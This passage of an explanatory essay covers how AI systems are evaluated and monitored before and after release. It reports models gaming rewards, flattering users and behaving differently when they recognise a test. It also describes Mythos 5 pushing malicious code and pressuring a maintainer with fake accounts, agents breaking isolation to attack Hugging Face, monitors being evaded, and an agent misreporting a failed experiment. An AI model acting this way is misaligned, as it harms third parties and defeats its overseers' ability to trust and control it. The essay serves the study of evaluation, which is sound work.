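If users' inattention were the main reason, annotators reading the users' conversations should still have found the faults, but in the like-for-like comparison their average fell from 6.30 on the scripted conversations to 2.84 on the field tests. The remaining explanations are the model's handling of the prompts and the prompts themselves. Seven of the eight prompts ask about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, one of them with the request "the more raw, the better". Several begin as if in the middle of a conversation ("Actually, this is what I meant"), which could easily confuse a model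 that received each one separately. The script may therefore have overstated the danger to ordinary users, although a model that handles an odd request about raw meat badly still has a fault worth fixing.

The fixed prompts seem to have been too easy for Pathfinder, since annotators gave it a perfect score of 0 on three of the five questions. Its score for breaking its rules was 3.87 when red-teamers attacked it and 3.42 when ordinary people planned trips, so it broke its rules even when users weren't attacking it.

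### How much weight can the scores bear?

NIST warns that comparing the three applications is not meaningful, because each is a different system doing a different task. Meal Planner's score of 6.30 does not mean that it is more than twice as risky as Pathfinder. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, so Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models.

Comparisons between levels for a single application are only slightly more informative. TV Spoilers had three fixed prompts, Pathfinder five and Meal Planner eight. One step on the seven-point scale changes a field tester's answer by 1.67 points, more than the gap between the two highest levels for Pathfinder or TV Spoilers.

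Some of the annotations look doubtful as well. On the question about low-value information, all three applications scored exactly 4.69 in red-teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three different products are unlikely to perform so similarly, so these results probably reflect the scoring more than the chatbots. NIST's broader category of questions about content received only 65 annotations across the whole pilot. Annotators also had difficulty judging violations. In the larger of NIST's two tallies, they gave 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 of those answers (15%) were that they could not tell.

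ARIA's field testing is also narrower than an impact assessment. In a questionnaire, testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, but those answers did not count towards the published scores. They also recorded only intentions, since nobody checked what the testers went on to do.

The details behind the overall scores may be more useful than the scores themselves. Przybocki, a NIST official, told GovCIO Media in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that the tree structure lets evaluators examine specific details. For TV Spoilers, the details suggest a quite different fix from the one an overall score of 4.29 might prompt, since stronger protection against spoilers could make the chatbot even less helpful. NIST has since listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026.

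### The same medical cases, with and without people

The Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues had far more participants than ARIA and provides stronger evidence that a model's score can fail to predict how well people will do when using it. On the same medical scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time.

A drop that large does not require anyone to behave very foolishly. Success depends on a chain of events, in which the user has to describe the problem well enough, the model has to suggest the right condition, and the user has to accept the suggestion. If users managed each of their two steps 60% of the time, the overall success rate would be

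0.6 × 0.949 × 0.6 ≈ 34%.

The two 60% figures are invented, but they show why a better model might not help much. Raising the model's success rate from 94.9% to 100% would bring the total only to 36%, while raising both of the users' rates to 80% would bring it to 61%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would think the product was nearly finished and might spend the next year improving the model, which already works well.

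The benchmark measured what the model could do with a complete description of the case, and the trial doesn't show that this measurement was wrong. A doctor who types in a full history may get similar results. But using the benchmark score to predict results for patients would be a mistake. An evaluator also can't correct for the difference by subtracting 60 points from every medical score, because the size of the drop depends on the users, the scenario and how the chatbot asks questions. A newer model that asks for missing symptoms might have a much smaller drop.

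### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Results can differ even when no users are involved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on it. Epoch also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable averaged 82% on these tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

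Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch had first run the test in October with slightly older models.

The percentages show the share of items a model met on the list Epoch would use to judge a person's work, not the share of tasks it completed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a human. Even 82% can be far from acceptable. If a task had 20 items and a model met each one with an independent 82% probability, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time.

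A benchmark with short, checkable answers could miss problems like one of the October failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion of such a report would be worthless even if every calculation were correct. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Benchmarks tend to contain the clearly defined tasks, which are easy to grade.

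The two measures had also disagreed in October, but in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but both scored about 65% at work. OpenAI's newer model then scored higher on the index, but no higher than 65% at work.

The 17-point gap is uncertain because the test has only 11 tasks. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error for the average difference would then be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The tasks also come from a single employer, which designed the test and graded the work by hand.

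Other tests produce different rankings. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, chip design and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. A single index can hide the same kind of variation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes an earlier reading of Epoch's index in which GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering.

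All these tests set tasks and score the results, so much of the disagreement must come from the choice of tasks and the standard for success. A company that wants a model for its research reports would learn more from testing models on ten of its old assignments than from a one-point difference on an index. The index is still the better guide to general progress, since no single employer's work could represent everyone's.

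### When do several methods find more?

Using several methods is worthwhile if they miss different things. Suppose a health chatbot has 100 faults. A benchmark misses 40% of them, red-teaming misses 50% and a field test misses 60%. If the misses are independent, so that a fault's escaping one method makes it no more likely to escape another, the share that all three miss is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 faults.

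If the misses overlap as much as possible, the other two methods also miss the 40 faults that the benchmark misses. The developer has then paid for three tests and found no more faults than the benchmark alone would have found. If the misses overlap as little as possible, the three methods together would find every fault.

The truth is likely to be somewhere between 12 and 40, because some faults are harder to find by any method. Suppose that half the faults are easy, and the three methods miss 10%, 20% and 30% of those. The other half are hard, and the methods miss 70%, 80% and 90%. The average miss rates are still 40%, 50% and 60%. But even if the misses are independent within each half, the share of faults that escape all three methods is

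0.5 × (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.255.

About 25 faults would remain, more than twice as many as the simple multiplication suggests, and nearly all of them would be hard ones.

A weak method can therefore be a better addition than a strong one. If a benchmark misses 40 of 100 faults, a second benchmark that misses the same 40 adds nothing. A field test that independently misses 60% of faults would cut the number of undetected faults from 40 to 24.

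Developers can roughly estimate how many faults a system has by comparing the lists from two kinds of testing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If red-teamers find 30 faults and field testers find 20, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two groups have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This again assumes that the two groups find faults independently. If both tend to find the same easy faults, the estimate will be too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

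ARIA's published scores don't allow this calculation because they measure average risk and don't identify individual faults. An evaluation that labelled each fault and recorded which levels found it would give much better evidence of whether the methods complement each other. It would also have to count false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly fails a sound system 10% of the time, at least one will do so about 27% of the time, and a developer who follows the worst score will make some unnecessary repairs.

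Methods that look different may still share a weakness. ARIA tested systems with scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users, but the pilot plan called for every scenario to be in English, and annotators judged conversations from all three levels. If they didn't know that a certain sauce contains nuts, they could have missed the danger in a scripted answer, a successful attack or a real meal plan. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing its health chatbot with benchmark cases, red-teamers and patients, but only in English. If many of its callers speak Somali, a few afternoons of testing with Somali-speaking nurses would probably reveal more than another thousand English prompts.

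## What can be learned only once people use the system?

A system can pass every test before release and still behave badly afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the evaluation gap. It notes that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, and that a general-purpose model has so many uses that thorough testing in advance is very difficult. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In addition, a fault too rare to appear in a test can still affect many people once millions use the system.

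### Real users ask other things

Test writers have to guess what people will ask and how they will phrase it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that language models were cautious about cause and effect 91.7% to 100% of the time when questions looked like academic problems, but far less often when the same models gave practical advice. A health chatbot might answer an exam question by explaining that people who take vitamins could be healthier for other reasons, then tell a tired user that vitamins will prevent colds.

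*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap to things a benchmark takes for granted. For a model *f*, it writes

*R*_D(*f*) − *R*_B(*f*) = Σ Γₐ,

where *R*_D is performance in deployment, *R*_B is performance on the benchmark, and each Γₐ is the change caused by one assumption *a* that fails in real use.

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two such assumptions failed: that users describe their symptoms fully and that they accept a correct suggestion. With the invented 60% rates used earlier, dropping the first assumption lowers the success rate from 94.9% to 56.9%, a loss of 38 points, and dropping the second lowers it by another 23. In the opposite order, the second assumption accounts for 38 points and the first for 23. Because the split depends on the order, the paper uses the formula only as a rough guide to which assumptions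 a developer should test first.

Some conditions do not yet exist during testing. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI agents, lists realistic users, rare interactions and drift (gradual change in how people use a product) among the things testers may be unable to observe before deployment. Simulated tools can also mislead testers. If a hospital tests its chatbot with a mock booking system that accepts every request, it will not learn what the chatbot tells a patient when the real system denies the chatbot access.

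### One in a million

Suppose that one conversation in a million produces a dangerous answer. The chance that the fault appears at least once in 10,000 randomly chosen test prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

In a billion conversations, the expected number of dangerous answers is 1,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so two conversations per user would have added up to a billion in a week.

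Testers would need about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once, and they would still have to notice it among 3 million answers. A red team might find it much sooner if it guessed the right topic, but some faults have no obvious trigger.

Developers can narrow the gap by testing a new model on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations to check how well these rates predicted the model's behaviour.

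The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. The replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that rates would stay the same.

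The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming training rewards that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the comparison was between successive versions of one product with much the same users.

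Even this method can miss very rare faults. The team set its threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or three conversations in 100,000, and a one-in-a-million fault is 30 times rarer. A developer also needs an existing product whose conversations it can replay, although Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still informative forecasts.

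### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its automated audits by having an investigator review each transcript with tools that interpret the model's internal activity. A judge model then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

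These figures come from Anthropic's documentation, but their meaning is disputed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company's wording makes it unclear even how common awareness was, and that the company says almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow the model to notice a test but encourage it to behave the same way regardless. On a plain reading, a score of 6 means that the model did not behave the same way. The choice in question could still be harmless. The audits also consist of contrived situations, so we should not expect the model to suspect a test in 43% of ordinary conversations.

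The direction of the measurement error depends on whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 32% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.8%. If a later version recognises 43%, the measured rate falls to 5.7%, although the model is no safer in real use. A model that behaves worse when it suspects a test would look more dangerous in an audit than it is.

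Researchers have found both effects. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* recounts a 2025 study in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest.

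The effect can also change from one model version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the result very tentative. Anthropic could run a larger version and publish the size of the effect.

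The reason a model suspects it is being tested also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. A chatbot asked to approve an enormous dose of morphine may suspect a test even if the patient is real, so its response may still be a fair guide to what it would do in a hospital. The response is much less useful if the chatbot suspects a test because the patient is called Test Patient 4.

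Developers can look for this problem by comparing tests with real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### The UK institute's replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network. Internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project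 and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work and edited that summary. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model continued the attack in every run they sampled. Yet when they asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

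Asking Mythos 5 in a benchmark whether such an attack was acceptable would therefore have badly misled evaluators about what it did during a long task. Most of the other models in the replay showed a similar gap between answers and actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

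A rough calculation suggests that test awareness is unlikely to explain all of Mythos 5.1's lower attack rate. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to reach an attack rate of 0.3%. Such a high recognition rate would be hard to reach but is possible, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

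In the original incident, the model had described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. An agent that misbehaves only when it classifies its situation as simulated can still do harm if the situation is real.

### How monitoring works

Developers can begin monitoring a system while their own staff are its only users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed its most worrying behaviour only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks involving several connected systems had been hard to test in such a short review.

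Suppose the health chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 100 of them. The simplest form of monitoring is for clinicians to read a random sample. This works well for common faults. If 2% of conversations contain a confusing answer, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and the 95% margin of error on the rate will be about 0.9 percentage points. But the same sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 100 dangerous conversations.

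To find those, the hospital needs automated flags. A classifier could screen every conversation and send the suspicious ones to a clinician. If it catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, and a clinician would need about 840 hours to check all the flags at five minutes each.

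A second automated stage can reduce that work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

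Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because the search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, and even an excellent classifier can't find incidents in logs it isn't given. The company discovered those transcripts only while assembling records for an outside evaluator.

Reviewers should also read some conversations that the classifier did not flag, since they have no other way to see what it missed. If they read 1,000 of these at random and find nothing wrong, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 conversations a month.

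User reports can reveal problems that no classifier was built to find, but they are a poor measure of how common a problem is because people must notice it and make the effort to report it. A patient is more likely to complain about a rude answer than about a polite one that omits a drug interaction she has never heard of.

When a report or a flag turns out to be serious, the hospital would want an incident record that includes the conversation, the version of the model and its instructions, the harm, when it was discovered and how the fault was fixed. Public records let other organisations check for the same fault. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, for instance, covers the UK case and attributes 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. Such records are still scarce, and Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well companies'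 safety practices work.

Monitoring is of little use unless somebody can act on it. The hospital should keep the previous version ready to run, name someone with the authority to restore it, even at a weekend, and decide beforehand what would justify restoring it. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

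### The sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI had to use that power in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after launching it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company saw at each stage.

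The problem began in training, where the update combined several changes, including better use of conversation memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the company's written standard for model behaviour discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

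Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger user trial would probably not have changed the decision to launch. The trial measured what users liked, and many of them liked the fault, because people often enjoy being agreed with. If 55% of users prefer a flattering answer, a trial with 1,000 people will measure that preference to within about 3 percentage points, and one with 100,000 to within 0.3, but both would favour the launch.

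The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users soon found ChatGPT praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones OpenAI wanted.

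By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. The account does not show how well these commitments worked.

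Sycophancy was common in the new version, so a few hundred test conversations scored for flattery would probably have exposed it before release, and the expert testers had come close to identifying it. Real use did teach OpenAI something about the stakes. Flattery matters more when somebody is deciding whether to stop eating than when they want a cake recipe, and the company said it had come to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

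### What monitoring misses

*The Illusion of Evaluation* notes that privacy restrictions on keeping or inspecting conversations can deprive developers of the data they need to understand failures. The OpenAI replay study used only chats from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions may well be right, but they can bias the results. People might choose a temporary chat because they want to discuss an overdose or an abusive partner, and a fault that appears mainly in such conversations would look rarer than it is.

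The hospital could ask a random group of patients for permission to review their conversations and follow up with them by telephone. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so this would only partly solve the problem.

Other harms, such as an infection that goes untreated after a reassuring answer, do not show up in conversation logs. Slow effects on jobs, learning or trust are even harder to detect, and measuring them requires comparing users with people who do not use the system.

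Automated monitors can also miss a problem when a model's faulty reasoning makes its actions look justified. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents. A monitor that checks the log of an agent's tool use is less likely to make this error.

Finally, monitoring detects most harm only after it has happened. Suppose the health chatbot has 30,000 conversations a day and a new version gives bad advice in one of every 1,000. That affects 30 patients a day. If 2% of them complain and the hospital investigates after six complaints, the investigation will start about ten days after the launch, when about 300 patients have received bad advice. Another 60 would receive it during a two-day repair.

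Releasing the new version to a tenth of patients would help only a little if the hospital simply waited for complaints. About 300 patients would still be affected before the hospital received six complaints, though this would take 100 days, and the two-day repair would add only six more patients. If clinicians instead searched for the fault and found it on the tenth day, the smaller release would have affected about 30 patients.

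## How do frontier AI companies order their tests, and what does the law require?

Frontier AI companies start testing their models during training and continue long after release. Outsiders have to piece together the order of the tests from system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model), blog posts and contracts. These suggest a common order, though the steps overlap. Developers run quick tests during training and review the model before their own staff use it. Benchmarks, red-teaming and some outside checks come before release to customers, and reports on the model's risks follow every few months.

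### Who sees the questions

Google advises developers to use four types of safety evaluation, based on its work on the Gemini models.

The team building the model runs development evaluations throughout training. It tests the model with hostile questions or a public benchmark, then compares the score with its launch criteria. If the makers of the health chatbot change its training to stop it recommending adult doses for babies, they first learn from these evaluations whether the change worked.

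A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. Google keeps these test sets under strict control and passes only general findings back to the developers. To guard against contamination, the group might tell the chatbot's makers that it is weak on infant doses, but not which questions it got wrong.

Red-teaming is less structured. Google suggests that specialists focus on areas that the other tests cover too loosely, or where the model has already done badly. In external evaluations, independent experts design their own tests.

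This is advice to other developers, so Google's own process before a launch may be less tidy. A company might run what looks like the same test twice because engineers use the development score to improve the model, while managers use the assurance score to decide whether to trust the improvement.

Anthropic divides the work similarly. A staff member explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that one group runs the evaluations and builds the safeguards, while a "second line of defense" reads the resulting reports and looks for flaws. Both groups work for Anthropic, so they rank low on Bogen's scale of independence, though few outsiders could match their access.

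OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking skills and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. Those working on hacking and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with them. Few organisations outside the big laboratories can run such an expensive experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods instead of repeating the work. It changed the final experiment in response to some of their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

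### Employees get the model first

Aspen Digital's phrase "built and deployed" doesn't fit these companies well, because their own staff are usually the first users. Employees may rely on a model to write code and run experiments long before the public can try it, which is already deployment. Some of that code may be used to train the next model, so one model can be deployed and used to build another at the same time.

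In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic intends to use Model 2 only internally, so a rule that required testing before release would not apply to it, even though the company's researchers might depend on it every day.

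Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model test it too late. While still in internal use, a misaligned model could copy itself onto company computers without permission or corrupt its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness. Its reputation comes from this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Model 2 alone shows that release is an unreliable deadline for testing.

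A company can instead review a model before giving staff access. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours first, but the model's most worrying behaviour emerged later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic judged the model's overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to speed up its risk-reduction work to keep risks low.

Internal use is therefore also a kind of test, somewhat like a field test. Mowshowitz considers a staff pilot valuable if the company monitors it properly. Its weakness is that staff are unusual users, since AI researchers mostly ask for help with AI research. Similarly, a hospital that let its nurses try the health chatbot for a month would hear about many faults, but it could miss those that appear when a frightened parent describes symptoms less clearly than a nurse would.

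### A model that failed its tests

Tests matter most when a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

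Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model with a planned release date, was a much more expensive decision and is good evidence that alignment tests can now outweigh commercial pressure, at least sometimes. It is weaker evidence about how strict the standard is, since OpenAI both set and applied it.

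GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company should be able to fix a model and try again, but repeated attempts make any fixed hurdle easier to clear. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If a company produces five unsafe versions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Training against the test would raise it further, so the assurance group has good reason to replace its questions between versions, whether or not luck played a part in GPT-6.2's release.

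Mowshowitz doubts that companies treat their written thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have made what look like good release decisions so far. Still, he wants them to honour thresholds even when a result seems not to count, because people in a hurry to launch can find a reason to dismiss almost any result.

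### From a find to a fixed test

A red team's discovery is most useful if the developer can check for it again. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes an early example, in which the company worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours. The experts learned to get past the model's defences and judged how much harmful biological information it could provide. Anthropic then developed quantitative tests from the exercise, aiming to automate the experts' knowledge so that it could run the tests repeatedly. OpenAI also lists supplying data for new evaluations as one purpose of red-teaming. Incidents can become tests too, as they did after OpenAI's sycophantic update and UK AISI's July incident.

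Gray Swan, an AI security company, has turned open competitions into benchmarks on a large scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Contestants mostly used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an attacker might put a line in an email telling the agent to forward the user's bank details. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded.

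The organisers built a benchmark from powerful attacks in the contest and tested 19 models on it. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Gray Swan keeps the attacks private.

The benchmark lets a developer test a new model against the best attacks from thousands of people without organising another contest. But the recorded attacks don't adapt when they fail, as a contestant would by changing a few words and trying again, so a model that blocks all of them may still be vulnerable to a slightly different one. The benchmark also covers only the contest's 44 scenarios, so it cannot reveal dangers outside them.

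How the attacks were selected also affects comparisons. Contestants refined their attacks against the models in the contest, and the benchmark kept attacks that had worked. A newer model might do better partly because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often transferred from one model to another, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem. Running new contests and replacing old attacks would help more.

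Even a regression test for a single fault needs some care, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose red-teamers find a request that makes the health chatbot recommend an overdose one time in five. If engineers change something irrelevant and rerun the request once, it will appear fixed 80% of the time. After ten reruns, the chance of a false all-clear is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

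and it takes 14 to bring it below 5%. Engineers should also try rewordings of the request that they did not use when making the repair.

### When a test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

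Testing a model for dangerous abilities can therefore be dangerous even before the model has customers. According to Apollo Research, testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Companies usually measure what a model can do and then decide on precautions, but this order does not work well if the measurement itself needs precautions.

Evaluators can take some fairly obvious precautions, such as cutting off internet access, checking that the isolation holds, watching the runs live and naming someone who can stop them. But a company may not know when these precautions have failed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the unintended internet access in its own tests only during a review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

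Monitoring therefore needs red-teaming as well. Two researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could evade OpenAI's internal monitors. METR reported in October that they had found several. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

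### Risk reports

A system card usually accompanies a new model and focuses on it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover its models together, including unreleased ones. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long.

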